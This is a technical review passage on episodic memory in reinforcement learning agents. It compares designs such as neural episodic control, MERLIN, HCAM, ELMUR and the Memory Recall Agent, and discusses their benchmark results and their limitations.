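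Some of neural episodic control's early lead may also have had little to do with memory. DQN and A3C clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so in Ms. Pac-Man they received the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, even though the ghost is worth more points. Neural episodic control used the real scores. However, it also learned much faster on Pong and Boxing, where clipping has no effect because all rewards already fall within that range.

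These results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers commonly test fast learning with 100,000 steps on 26 Atari games, which is 400,000 frames or about two hours of play (*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, 2026). On a scale where 1 is human performance, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, report a score of 0.84 for an agent called BBF and 0.96 for a group of five BBF networks that share their estimates. These scores average the middle half of all results, so they can't be compared directly with the medians from 2017. Still, neural episodic control reached only 16.7 per cent with more than twice as much play.

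Both newer agents use stored experiences to train large networks repeatedly, rather than looking up stored returns when choosing an action. Pritzel and colleagues had argued that networks learn slowly because each update must be small. Making more updates per experience, while limiting overfitting with measures such as periodically resetting part of the network, has since removed much of that disadvantage.

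### When the best outcome was luck

A record of best returns is a good guide only if the same action tends to have the same result. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 2 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average, but after a single win the agent's table lists its value as 10, and later losses never lower it.

An agent that starts with the sure reward might avoid the gamble for a while. Blundell and colleagues' agent took a random action 0.5 per cent of the time. With two options, it would try the gamble about once in 400 decisions and first win after about 4,000 decisions. It would then gamble nearly every time, and its average reward would fall from about 2 to about 1. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that their rule produces strongly risk-seeking behaviour when outcomes are random. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach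 to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) likewise objects that agents in such environments should use the expected return rather than the maximum.

The problem is worst when exact states recur. If every state is slightly different, each entry holds a single outcome, and the average of the nearest entries is a fair, though noisy, estimate. The average for the gamble would exceed 2 about 9 per cent of the time with 11 neighbours, and about 1 per cent of the time with the 50 neighbours used in neural episodic control.

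Neural episodic control also handles repeated states better, because its update lets a value fall. But a high learning rate gives too much weight to recent luck. If α = 0.5 and the gamble's value is correctly 1, one win raises it to 5.5. A loss then lowers it to 2.75, which is still above the sure reward of 2, and a second loss lowers it to 1.375. With α = 0.05, a win would raise the value to only 1.45 and the agent would keep taking the sure reward, but it would also learn more slowly if the gamble really improved.

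Noisy estimates cause a related problem even when the world is predictable, because the option with the highest estimate is often one the agent has overestimated. Suppose two options are each worth 5, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher estimate will be 5.5 on average. *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) reduced this bias by using one network to decide which stored continuation looks best and another to estimate its value. If the two networks' errors are independent, the second network's estimate in this example averages 5. Removing this safeguard led to severe overestimation and much worse performance in some simulated robot tasks, especially one with a humanoid body.

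Two networks don't solve the gamble, however, because the 10 was a real reward and not an error of estimation. Hu and colleagues proved that their agent's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

2μ / (1 − γ)

where μ is the largest gap between the best return an action could produce and its expected return. The gamble has a gap of 10 − 1 = 9. Even for a single decision, with γ = 0, the bound allows a loss of 18, which is more than any option pays. The guarantee is useful only when luck plays a small part.

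Stored returns can also be too low. In *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021), they tended to fall below the current policy's true value because the agent had earned them earlier, when it was less skilled. The agent used them to reduce a network's overestimates of that value.

### Averaging over whole trajectories

*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (Le, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2021) addresses randomness in several ways. Its keys describe the whole run so far instead of a single state. The LSTM that produces these keys learns by taking a noisy version of an earlier step and reconstructing the step that followed. One misleading observation therefore has less influence on what the agent retrieves.

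When a run ends, the agent adjusts several nearby entries towards the new return, with the closest entries moving most. If the situation is already in the store, five entries match it about equally well, and the overall learning rate is 0.5, each entry moves a tenth of the way. One win on the gamble then raises their values from 1 to 1.9, not quite enough to make the agent give up the sure 2. The design is still somewhat optimistic, because the best setting averaged neighbouring values in 70 per cent of lookups and took the highest in the rest.

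To choose an action, the agent predicts the immediate reward and what the key would be afterwards, then looks up the value of that predicted key. It adds this to an estimate from a DQN:

Q = f × Q_memory + Q_network

Another small network sets f, the weight on memory, between 0 and 1 based on the run so far. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) also combined a table of returns with a slow-learning network, but earlier combinations fixed this weight in advance. Le and colleagues found that in a pole-balancing task with noisy rewards, their agent relied mostly on memory at first and on the network later, much as people rely less on working memory as their slower learning catches up.

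It was the only agent to solve that task fully within 10,000 steps. The best-return agent learned quickly but never solved it. Neural episodic control failed to learn the harder noisy tasks despite averaging its values, which suggests that averaging alone isn't enough. Tests that removed parts of the agent also suggest this. In a task where a car must climb a hill and half of its observations fail to update, the agent learned more slowly if each return changed only one entry, but it didn't learn at all without the recall exercise. The network was also essential, since memory alone did badly in the noisy control tasks.

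On Atari, the agent reached a median of 117.2 per cent of human performance after 10 million frames, more than twice the score of neural episodic control. This is evidence that the agent learns quickly, but it barely tests how well the agent handles the gamble, because these games involve little randomness.

Some newer designs store failures. In *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026), a simulated robot records the last steps before each fall. It then considers several possible actions at each step and favours those least like the ones that preceded falls in similar positions. Across three learning algorithms and four simulated bodies, the method needed on average 33 per cent less experience to reach the same performance. A robot that remembers only its falls might avoid an action that nearly always works. The method limits this risk by choosing only among actions the policy suggests, and the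 robots' best returns rose in all twelve combinations of algorithm and body.

Other researchers have extended episodic control to language models. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to enrich the description of each state, and *MemRL* (2026) learns values for a language-model agent's stored memories. Many other agents retrieve past experiences instead of their returns, and the policy determines how to use them.

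### Bonuses for reaching somewhere new

Stored returns are little help until the agent has found a reward. When rewards are rare, designers often add a bonus for novelty. A lifelong bonus compares each observation with all the agent's past observations, while an episodic bonus compares it only with those from the current run. If the delivery robot worked in a different building every day, a lifelong bonus would shrink as corridors in general became familiar, but an episodic bonus would still reward it for exploring each building.

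One episodic bonus, E3B, turns each observation into a list of features φ and pays

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

where C is a matrix that summarises the features met so far in the run:

C = λI + (sum of φφᵀ over earlier steps)

In the simplest case, each square of a grid has its own feature and λ = 1. The bonus is then 1 for the first visit to a square, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. Another bonus, NovelD, rewards only the first visit in a run, and only if the new observation is sufficiently more novel than the previous one, with novelty measured over the agent's lifetime.

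Both bonuses depend on a record of the current run, but neither lets the agent recall what happened, because each bonus is a number added to the reward during training. To use what it discovers, the agent needs a memory that its policy can read.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, a study from August 2026, tested how these bonuses interact with recurrent memory. They trained five kinds of recurrent network and one network without memory on three tasks, with E3B, NovelD or no bonus:

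- In MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the run.
- MiniGrid-Memory is the object-matching task that Cherepanov and colleagues used, but here the agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so it has to look for the first object.
- In TinyReproduce, it sees ten symbols in a fixed order and must repeat them backwards. Nothing it does changes what it sees.

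The table gives success rates with and without the E3B bonus, averaged over ten training runs in which the agent earned a reward only for success. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet are linear recurrent networks that store associations in a matrix, and Mamba-2 is a linear model that adjusts how much it forgets based on the input.

| Network | MysteryPath | MiniGrid-Memory | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
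| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.91 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.76 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

In MysteryPath, the bonus helped some networks far more than others, because exploring the path is useless to an agent that can't remember it. In MiniGrid-Memory, it brought the weakest recurrent networks up to roughly the level of the best. Once the agent has found the object, it only has to remember one thing, which any of these networks can do. The bonus made almost no difference in TinyReproduce, where there is nothing to explore.

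Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that in MysteryPath the bonus amplifies differences in memory capacity. Their results fit a narrower claim, that a bonus helps when an agent has to search for information and its network can learn to retain that kind of information. The GRU and LSTM gained least from the bonus in MysteryPath but did best by far on TinyReproduce, so "capacity" can't mean a general ability to remember. The networks also shared one set of training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

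A second experiment varied which behaviour was rewarded. When MysteryPath also gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75 per cent of the time without an exploration bonus, and E3B reduced this to 61 per cent. When the extra rewards came about as often but were for returning to familiar squares, every recurrent network fell to 7 per cent or less without a bonus, and E3B brought RetNet back to 55 per cent. Frequent rewards therefore remove the need for a bonus only if they encourage what the task requires. Even then, the choice of bonus matters, since NovelD raised GatedDeltaNet from 67 to 82 per cent when progress was rewarded.

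In MysteryPath, a penalty of just 1/128 for each wrong step reduced every network's success rate to zero when there was no exploration bonus, even though an agent that knew the path would never incur the penalty. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew were safe until time ran out. Adding either the E3B or the NovelD bonus got them exploring again. Per step, E3B's bonus was about 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet's success rate recovered to between 58 and 59 per cent with both, so the bonus didn't have to outweigh the penalty.

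## How do agents retrieve past events and feed them to the policy?

A stored return records the total reward that followed an action, so it stops being useful when the agent's goal changes. If the delivery robot had stored only the returns from its routes to the third floor, they wouldn't help it find a charging point it passed on the way. An agent can instead store the experience itself, but the policy must then learn to interpret what it retrieves, whereas an agent that looks up returns can simply choose the action with the highest one.

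The designer of an episodic memory store has to decide what to write, when to write it and how to search for it later. These choices affect one another. For example, writing at every step misses nothing, but it fills the store with near-identical entries that are hard to tell apart during a search. The simplest approach is to learn all three choices by training the whole agent, including the part that writes, to earn more reward.

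### Storing what the agent can predict

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, tested RL-MEM, an agent that combines an LSTM with a table of memories. At every step, the agent writes a vector to an empty row, and reward trains both the writing and the reading. But they truncated backpropagation, so the learning signal reached back only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds of play, while the longest task lasted six minutes.

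Their own agent, MERLIN, learns what to write by predicting its observations, which gives it something to learn from at every step. It works as follows:

1. The agent uses its memory to predict a short description, z, of what it is about to observe.
2. It receives the observation, which includes an image, its own speed and its last reward, and corrects z. In three-dimensional environments, this compresses more than 10,000 numbers into 200.
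3. It writes the corrected z to the next row of memory.
4. Other networks try to reconstruct the observation from z and to predict the return. Training reduces their errors and the gap between the predicted and corrected descriptions.

In MERLIN, the policy can read the state variable z and the memory, but its learning signal can't change how the agent forms them. The agent therefore doesn't have to discover through trial and error which memories would have been useful. Reward still affects what MERLIN stores, because z has to help predict the return. Performance fell badly when Wayne and colleagues removed the return prediction, but z lost sensory information when they gave that prediction too much weight.

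To search its memory, MERLIN produces a key and measures its similarity c to each row. Row j then gets the weight

wⱼ = exp(βcⱼ) / (sum of exp(βc) over all rows)

where the network chooses β at each step. If three rows have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, β = 1 gives them weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, which blends all three. With β = 10 the best match gets 98 per cent of the weight, so the agent recalls almost a single moment.

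Recalling an event is often useful because of what happened next. MERLIN therefore builds up, alongside each z, an average of the descriptions that followed, giving the most weight to those that came soonest after it. In one task, the agent had to find out which objects in a room were good and which were bad. A simple classifier could tell whether an object was good with 63 per cent accuracy from the z stored just before the agent first consumed it, and with 93 per cent accuracy from the average stored alongside that z.

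In the main navigation tests, agents started in unfamiliar buildings and were scored on how many times they reached a goal in 90 seconds. After each success the agent restarted from a random place, so remembering the goal's location was useful. The human scores come from two professional game testers.

| Building | MERLIN | RL-MEM | LSTM only | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
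| No skyline to steer by | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Larger | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

RL-MEM did no better than the LSTM, so a large memory store did not help here when the agent had to learn to use it from reward alone. This is only partly because the learning signal reached back over a short span of time. When Wayne and colleagues made that span ten times longer, RL-MEM improved on a few tasks but still did worse than MERLIN. RL-MEM also failed at a card game in which the agent turns over cards to find matching pairs, even though the signal reached back over the whole game, while MERLIN learned to play it optimally.

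Another test shows that stored experiences can help where stored returns can't. The agent collected apples in a T-shaped maze, passing a different object in each arm, and then collected more in a long corridor. Back in the maze, it saw one of the two objects in a glass case and had to choose which of two closed doors hid the matching object. The objects had no value when the agent first saw them, so it had no return to store. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while the other agents guessed.

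### Restoring an earlier state

An agent can also store what it had worked out by the end of a task. An LSTM agent that trains on many related tasks can learn to solve new ones without changing its weights, by using its recurrent state to keep track of what it tries. Resetting that state for the next task erases what the agent found, so it has to learn the old task again if that task returns.

Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, gave such an agent a key-value store. At the end of each RL episode, the agent writes its LSTM's cell state to the store, under a key that describes the context, such as a barcode it could see during the task. When a similar context returns, the agent retrieves the closest entry, m, and adds it to its current state:

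cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ nₜ + rₜ ⊙ mₜ

The first two terms are the ordinary LSTM update. The new reinstatement gate r controls how much of the old state comes back:

rₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here x is the current input, h is the LSTM's previous output, and σ maps each result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one entry of the cell state was 0.8 when the agent last left this context and has since been reset to 0. With r = 0.9 and no new input, it becomes 0.72, so the agent resumes roughly where it stopped. *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (2021) applies tanh to m before adding it. When the context is new, it sets m to zero, which leaves an ordinary LSTM.

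Adding m directly works because it has the same format as the current state, so the rest of the network can already use it. When Ritter and colleagues instead fed m in as an extra input, performance dropped to chance. They took the idea of adding m directly partly from Hoskin and colleagues' evidence that episodic recall influences the contents of working memory.

In the first experiment, the agent had ten pulls on a set of ten levers. One lever gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, so random pulls would earn 1.8 rewards on average, and always pulling the best lever would earn 9. A barcode identified the best lever. Ten barcodes each came up ten times, and then the experimenters changed which lever went with each barcode and emptied the store. The agent far outperformed both an ordinary LSTM and an LSTM that received the barcode as an input.

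In the second experiment, handwritten characters replaced the barcodes, and each character looked slightly different every time. The agent lost less reward each time a character returned. Its weights were frozen, so the improvement must have come from the store. The agent also learned to return to hidden goals in a small maze. On its second visit to a maze, it took one of the shortest paths in every example that Ritter and colleagues show.

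Restoring a whole state could bring back details that no longer apply. Ritter and colleagues tested this with levers that each had their own symbol and kept appearing in new pairs. A retrieved state then usually contained information about a lever that was no longer there, but the agent still did well. How it ignored the irrelevant information is less clear. In a separate task, the reinstatement gate opened wider once the agent began to see cues to earlier RL episodes, as it should. But the gate's average value was 0.365 before correct choices and 0.358 before wrong ones, a difference too small to explain much.

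These experiments also made two of the designer's three choices easy. Each task had a clear end, which determined when to write to memory. The contexts came with ready-made keys, either barcodes or the output of a network already trained on handwritten characters, so the agent never had to learn to recognise a familiar situation.

### Recalling a stretch of time

A single vector may not be enough to recall an event that unfolds over time, such as a dance. *Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM), which stores short sequences and searches them in two stages.

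HCAM divides the past into chunks of fixed length, such as 32 steps. It stores the network's internal activity at every step of a chunk, together with a summary key, which is the average over those steps. To recall something, it turns the present situation into a query and compares this with every summary key. Exponential weights like MERLIN's then give each chunk a relevance R. HCAM keeps only the k most relevant chunks and looks inside each one with attention, the form of key-value lookup that transformers use. It compares the present with each step in the chunk and returns a weighted average. The final result is

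sum over the k chosen chunks of Rᵢ × (what attention finds in chunk i)

If three chunks have relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and k = 2, HCAM attends within the first two chunks and sums the results, weighted by 0.6 and 0.3. The network adds this sum to its current activity. HCAM repeats the search in each of the network's four layers, so different layers can retrieve different chunks.

Searching in two stages takes much less computation than ordinary attention. With 100 chunks of 32 steps and k = 1, HCAM makes 132 comparisons per search, 100 with the chunk summaries and 32 within the chosen chunk. With k = 8, it would make 356. Ordinary attention over the same history would make 3,200.

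The learning signal doesn't pass back into HCAM's stored chunks, so the agent can't learn from a later success what it should have stored. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that trains the agent to reconstruct what it currently sees and reads. Without this loss, the agents did little better than chance at the dance task described below and even worse at learning words. The Memory Recall Agent in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, which combines an LSTM with a memory store, uses a similar auxiliary loss.

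### Dances, hidden objects and new words

In the ballet task, the agent watches up to eight dancers perform one at a time. Each dance lasts 16 steps, and no single step is enough to identify it. The agent must then go to the dancer that, for example, danced in a circle.

In the hidden-object task, an object jumps out of each of three boxes and goes back in. The lids close, and the agent must turn away and then go to the box that contains a named object.

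In the word task, the agent learns the names of three objects from one exposure to each. It then does unrelated tasks, called distractors, before it has to find one of the objects by name.

The table gives success rates in per cent, each averaged over three training runs, for HCAM, an LSTM and GTrXL, the caching transformer that did badly in the Endless T-Maze. GTrXL's results often varied widely between runs.

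| Task | HCAM | GTrXL | LSTM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dances, 16-step delays | 99.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 50 |
| 8 dances, 16-step delays | 98.1 | 65.7 | 25.2 | 12.5 |
| 8 dances, 48-step delays | 97.2 | 49.2 | 29.7 | 12.5 |
| Hidden objects, no delays | 96.7 | 82.2 | 33.2 | 33 |
| Hidden objects, 30-second delays | 91.7 | 46.1 | 34.8 | 33 |
| Words, after 10 distractors | 93.0 | 76.7 | 21.0 | 33 |
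| Words from the first of 4 RL episodes | 82.8 | 49.3 | 19.8 | 33 |
| Words from the first of 2 RL episodes, 5 distractors in each | 71.1 | 48.7 | 22.9 | 33 |

The LSTM fell below the guessing rate on the word tasks partly because it often ran out of time before the final question.

GTrXL did poorly with eight dances even when the whole run was short enough for it to attend to every step. Its difficulty was therefore using the relevant moments among many others, rather than reaching back far enough. When Lampinen and colleagues restricted its attention to the 16 best-matching steps, it did no better at the ballet and failed to learn the word task. Grouping steps into chunks evidently matters, but the chunks needn't line up with the dances, since HCAM also did well with chunks of 12 steps.

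HCAM learned the ballet task fairly well with k = 1, but it learned the hidden-object task with long delays only when k was at least 4. The full reduction from 3,200 comparisons to 132 is therefore not always possible. These tests used only one training run per setting.

The last two rows of the table are the most surprising, because HCAM remembered words for longer than its training had required. During training, the agent's memory was empty at the start of every RL episode, and the agent had to recall only the words it had just learned. Lampinen and colleagues then kept the memory across several RL episodes, each with its own new words, and asked about a word from the first. HCAM usually found the right object. Its search probably still worked because it depends on content, so an old chunk can match a query as well as a recent one. The agent's attention fits this explanation, since every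 layer attended more to the first set of words when the question was about one of them.

A software bug had inflated earlier results on the word task by giving HCAM a longer stretch of ordinary attention than intended. After fixing it, Lampinen and colleagues switched to the slightly easier tests shown in the table. On the original tests, the corrected agent beat chance in two of three cases.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested HCAM on a task where an agent learns its way around a neighbourhood from street photographs. HCAM earned an average reward of 26.8, GTrXL earned 19.9, and MERLIN earned about half as much as HCAM. They attribute the gap to storing sequences instead of single vectors. This is plausible, but MERLIN also differs from HCAM in other ways, such as using LSTMs instead of a transformer.

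### Deciding what to discard

HCAM stores every step, which Lampinen and colleagues considered feasible for tens of thousands of steps. At MERLIN's rate of 15 steps a second, 50,000 steps would last less than an hour. MERLIN's memory has 1,350 rows, exactly one for each step of a 90-second run. In longer runs, it overwrites the row it has read least.

Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, chose a simpler rule for a transformer with a fixed number of memory slots in each layer. The agent processes its experience in short segments and writes to one slot per layer at the end of each. When every slot is full, it updates the one it has left unchanged for longest:

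new contents = λ × (proposed contents) + (1 − λ) × (old contents)

With λ = 0.5, only an eighth of the original contents would remain after three updates. But the network computes the proposed contents partly from the old ones, so it can learn to copy an important cue forward. ELMUR always made the correct turn in T-maze corridors of up to a million steps, about 100,000 times the length it could attend to directly. It also had the best success rate on 21 of 23 simulated robot tasks that required memory.

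ELMUR learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so these results don't show that an agent could learn to use such a memory from reward. The corridor has only one cue, so the agent never needs to replace anything in memory. Shchendrigin and colleagues find the same limitation in most memory benchmarks.

Other recent designs use RL to train the memory's own operations. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a 2026 survey, describes SAM2RL, a 2025 system that learns which images to replace in a visual memory and does better than fixed rules. In *Organize then Retrieve* (2026), a language-model agent takes a series of actions to search folders and files of past information. It earns more reward for finding more of the necessary evidence and retrieving less of anything else. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes several language-model systems that, like HCAM, search summaries first and details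 second. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) still lists deciding when one event ends and the next begins as an open problem.

### Are these memories episodic?

All three main designs can store something after a single exposure, as Tulving's concept requires, but they do less well on his other criteria.

| Criterion | MERLIN | Episodic LSTM | HCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A short description of each step | Only the agent's final state | Internal activity at each step |
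| When it happened | No separate record | No separate record | Order of steps within a chunk |
| Where it happened | Only if the description includes it | Only if the state or key includes it | Only if the activity includes it |
| Lasts beyond the RL episode | No | Yes, until the experimenters empty the store | Not normally |

The episodic LSTM is furthest from Tulving's idea of episodic memory, because it stores the internal state the agent reached, not the events that produced it. It also best illustrates Murphy and colleagues' complaint that nobody can decode an agent's stored states into the original experience. The complaint applies less to MERLIN, which learns to reconstruct images from its descriptions. HCAM comes closest to replaying an event in sequence, but its fixed chunks can begin or end mid-event.

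The lack of explicit timestamps matters in tasks such as cued alternation, where only the latest matching trial helps. Murphy and colleagues propose recording a timestamp whenever an object enters or leaves the agent's working memory, so that the agent can move forwards or backwards through its past, but they had built only parts of this system. The model in *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* can search by what happened, when or where, and its simulated animals behave differently depending on which of these they search by. ELMUR also records when it last updated each slot and learns how much weight to give memories of different ages.

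None of this would give an agent the feeling of reliving an event, which Tulving also considered essential. *Synthesizing the temporal self*, a paper on memory in robots, notes that this feeling remains relatively neglected even in research on people.

Many designers think only the function of episodic memory matters. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat episodic memory as the retrieval of stored experiences, rather than reliance on what a network has learned in its weights. In their view, its function is to let an agent use an experience for a purpose the agent didn't have at the time. They trained RL agents to find objects in a set of mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, five of which were never goals during training, although the agents often passed them. Agents that could retrieve earlier episodes from the same maze found these five more often than agents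 without retrieval did, but far less often than they found the other objects.

That experiment only partly supports the functional view, because the researchers searched for the memories themselves. They gave the agent at least one relevant memory along with some irrelevant ones, so the result shows that a past event is useful once the agent has it, but not that the agent could have found it. Retrieval also did not help with the new goals unless each RL episode in training included several goals, which gave the agent practice at reusing what it had just seen.

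Tulving would probably not have accepted the reply. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, he distinguished memory systems by their processes, forms of representation and basis in the brain as well as by their function. Function is the more useful standard for an engineer, but it is stricter than it first appears. If episodic memory is meant to make old experience available for new goals, a store that the agent wipes at every reset can do that only within a single RL episode.

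## What happens when one agent has both memories?

MERLIN and the episodic LSTM each combine a recurrent network with a store, so they have both memories. But MERLIN also learned from a different training signal than the agents it was compared with, so its lead doesn't show how much each memory contributed. To separate their contributions, Faulkner and colleagues built a single agent, the Memory Recall Agent, and tested it on 13 tasks with different parts of the agent removed.

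### How the Memory Recall Agent works

The agent has an LSTM for working memory and a key-value store for episodic memory. At each step it does the following:

1. An image network compresses what the agent sees into a vector x.
2. The agent combines x with the LSTM's previous output h to make a query: qₜ = W_q[xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_q.
3. It finds the ten stored entries with keys nearest to the query, and averages the LSTM outputs stored in them.
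4. The LSTM takes in x and this average, m, and produces a new output h. The agent uses h to choose an action and estimate the return.
5. The agent writes x and h to the store, with the key kₜ = W_k[xₜ, hₜ] + b_k.

The average in step 3 uses the same inverse-distance weights as the delivery robot's lookup. The stored values are old LSTM outputs, so the agent recalls what its working memory produced earlier.

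The store holds up to 1,024 or 2,048 steps, depending on the task. Once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest, and the agent wipes everything at the end of the RL episode.

If the agent sees an image at step 100 and needs it at step 900, ordinary backpropagation would have to carry the learning signal back through 800 LSTM updates. Faulkner and colleagues instead send the signal straight from the lookup at step 900 to the weights W_k and b_k that produce the keys, a method they call jumpy backpropagation. To make this possible, the agent stores x and h with each key and recalculates the ten nearest keys with its current weights.

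The signal stops there, because the method treats the stored x and h as fixed. The agent therefore learns how to find an old entry but, like HCAM, needs an auxiliary loss to learn what to store. The agent uses h to pick out the image that came a certain number of steps later from among other images in the same run. It gives each candidate the score

exp(xᵀMh)

where M contains learned weights, with a separate M for each number of steps ahead. If the true image scores 4 and three others score 1, 1 and 2, the agent gives the true one a probability of 4/8. Training raises this probability, which encourages h to carry information about what is coming. This is a contrastive loss, because the agent learns by telling the right answer from wrong ones. Faulkner and colleagues compared it with a reconstruction loss, which trains the agent to reproduce its current inputs.

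### Thirteen tasks at four sizes

The tasks come from four families. The first four tasks in the table take place in PsychLab, a simulated psychology laboratory where the agent looks at a screen.

| Task | What the agent must do | Sizes in training | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping | Look in the direction that went with an image when it first appeared | 50 trials | 75 trials |
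| Continuous Recognition | Indicate whether an image has appeared before | 50 trials | 75 trials |
| Change Detection | Indicate whether two images differ | Delays of 2–8 or 64–128 seconds | 130–250 seconds |
| What Then Where | See a digit, then find it among four digits, then look to where it was | Delays of 4–8 or 32–128 seconds | 132–256 seconds |
| Spot the Difference (four versions) | Find the object that differs between two rooms | Usually a delay of 0 or 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
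| Goal Navigation (four versions) | Return to a goal from random starting points | Usually arenas 10 or 20 units wide | 25 units |
| Transitive Inference | Learn the order of objects from neighbouring pairs, then compare two that never appeared together | Chains of 5 or 7 objects | 8 objects |

Agents trained on the small and large sizes. The interpolation test used a size in between, and the extrapolation test used one larger than both. Both tests also changed the images, colours, digits, movements or goal locations, so a drop in score can come from the new size or from the new material. In the first two tasks, the interpolation test had 40 trials, so it was shorter than anything in training.

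### The store and the auxiliary loss work best together

The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. A feedforward network has no recurrent state.

| Agent | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 33.9 | 23.0 | 19.7 |
| Feedforward + store | 42.3 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Feedforward + store + contrastive loss | 62.6 | 45.4 | 41.3 |
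| LSTM | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| LSTM + contrastive loss | 77.6 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| LSTM + store | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| LSTM + store + contrastive loss (the full agent) | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

In training, replacing the feedforward network with an LSTM added 39 points without a store and 36 with one. On average, neither memory made the other much more or less useful, although a modest effect could have gone undetected because the standard errors were about six points. The store and the contrastive loss did strengthen each other. Adding only the store to the LSTM gained 5.7 points, adding only the loss gained 4.6, and adding both gained 19.9. One likely reason is that the store preserves whatever the LSTM produces, and the loss makes that output more useful to preserve.

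The store also helped the LSTM more in the two tests, by about 10 points in each, than in training. The exact sizes of these gaps should be treated with some caution. A plain average of the full agent's training scores would be well above 100, so the published averages probably limit the influence of tasks on which agents beat people.

### Which tasks needed which memory

The next table shows rewards in training on 11 of the tasks. It leaves out the two navigation tasks with a visible goal.

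| Task | LSTM | LSTM + store | LSTM + loss | Store + loss, no LSTM | Full agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visuomotor Mapping | 33.4 | 50.0 | 30.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Continuous Recognition | 27.1 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 49.4 |
| Change Detection | 26.4 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 49.1 | 47.6 |
| What Then Where | 37.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 50.0 |
| Spot the Difference: Basic | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
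| Spot the Difference: Passive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Spot the Difference: Multi-Object | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Spot the Difference: Motion | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Invisible goal, buildings | 27.2 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 10.7 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Invisible goal, empty arena | 7.6 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Transitive Inference | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 5.4–6.6 |

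Faulkner and colleagues report that the store improved scores on nine tasks in training and on six in each of the two tests. Some of the gains were tiny, such as a rise from 0.46 to 0.47 in the Basic version of Spot the Difference. The store mattered most in Visuomotor Mapping and Continuous Recognition, where an agent can succeed by finding an exact match for a single image. With the store and the contrastive loss, the agent did about as well as people on both tasks even without an LSTM. In Continuous Recognition, the LSTM alone earned about as much as guessing would. This is hard to see in the averages because their scale sets zero at the score of an agent that acts at random. Such an agent rarely completes a response, so one that completes its responses but guesses scores about 50.

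In Change Detection, adding only the store made no difference, but adding only the contrastive loss raised the LSTM from chance to human-level performance. The loss worked nearly as well with a store and no LSTM. Either memory could therefore hold the first image, and the agent's difficulty was learning to represent it usefully.

The plain LSTM did best on the What Then Where task. Once the four digits appear, the agent can forget which digit it was looking for and remember only a direction, an update that suits working memory. The additions to the LSTM also made training less reliable, with standard errors of about five or six points compared with 0.14 for the plain LSTM.

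Two versions of Spot the Difference help explain the combined effect of the store and the loss. In the Passive version, the agent can't avoid seeing the blocks, and the LSTM alone scored 0.95. In the Basic version, the agent can leave the first room without looking at the blocks, and the LSTM alone scored 0.46. Adding the store and the loss raised the Basic score to 0.90. The two versions place similar demands on memory, so the LSTM agent's difficulty in the Basic version was probably learning to look at the blocks.

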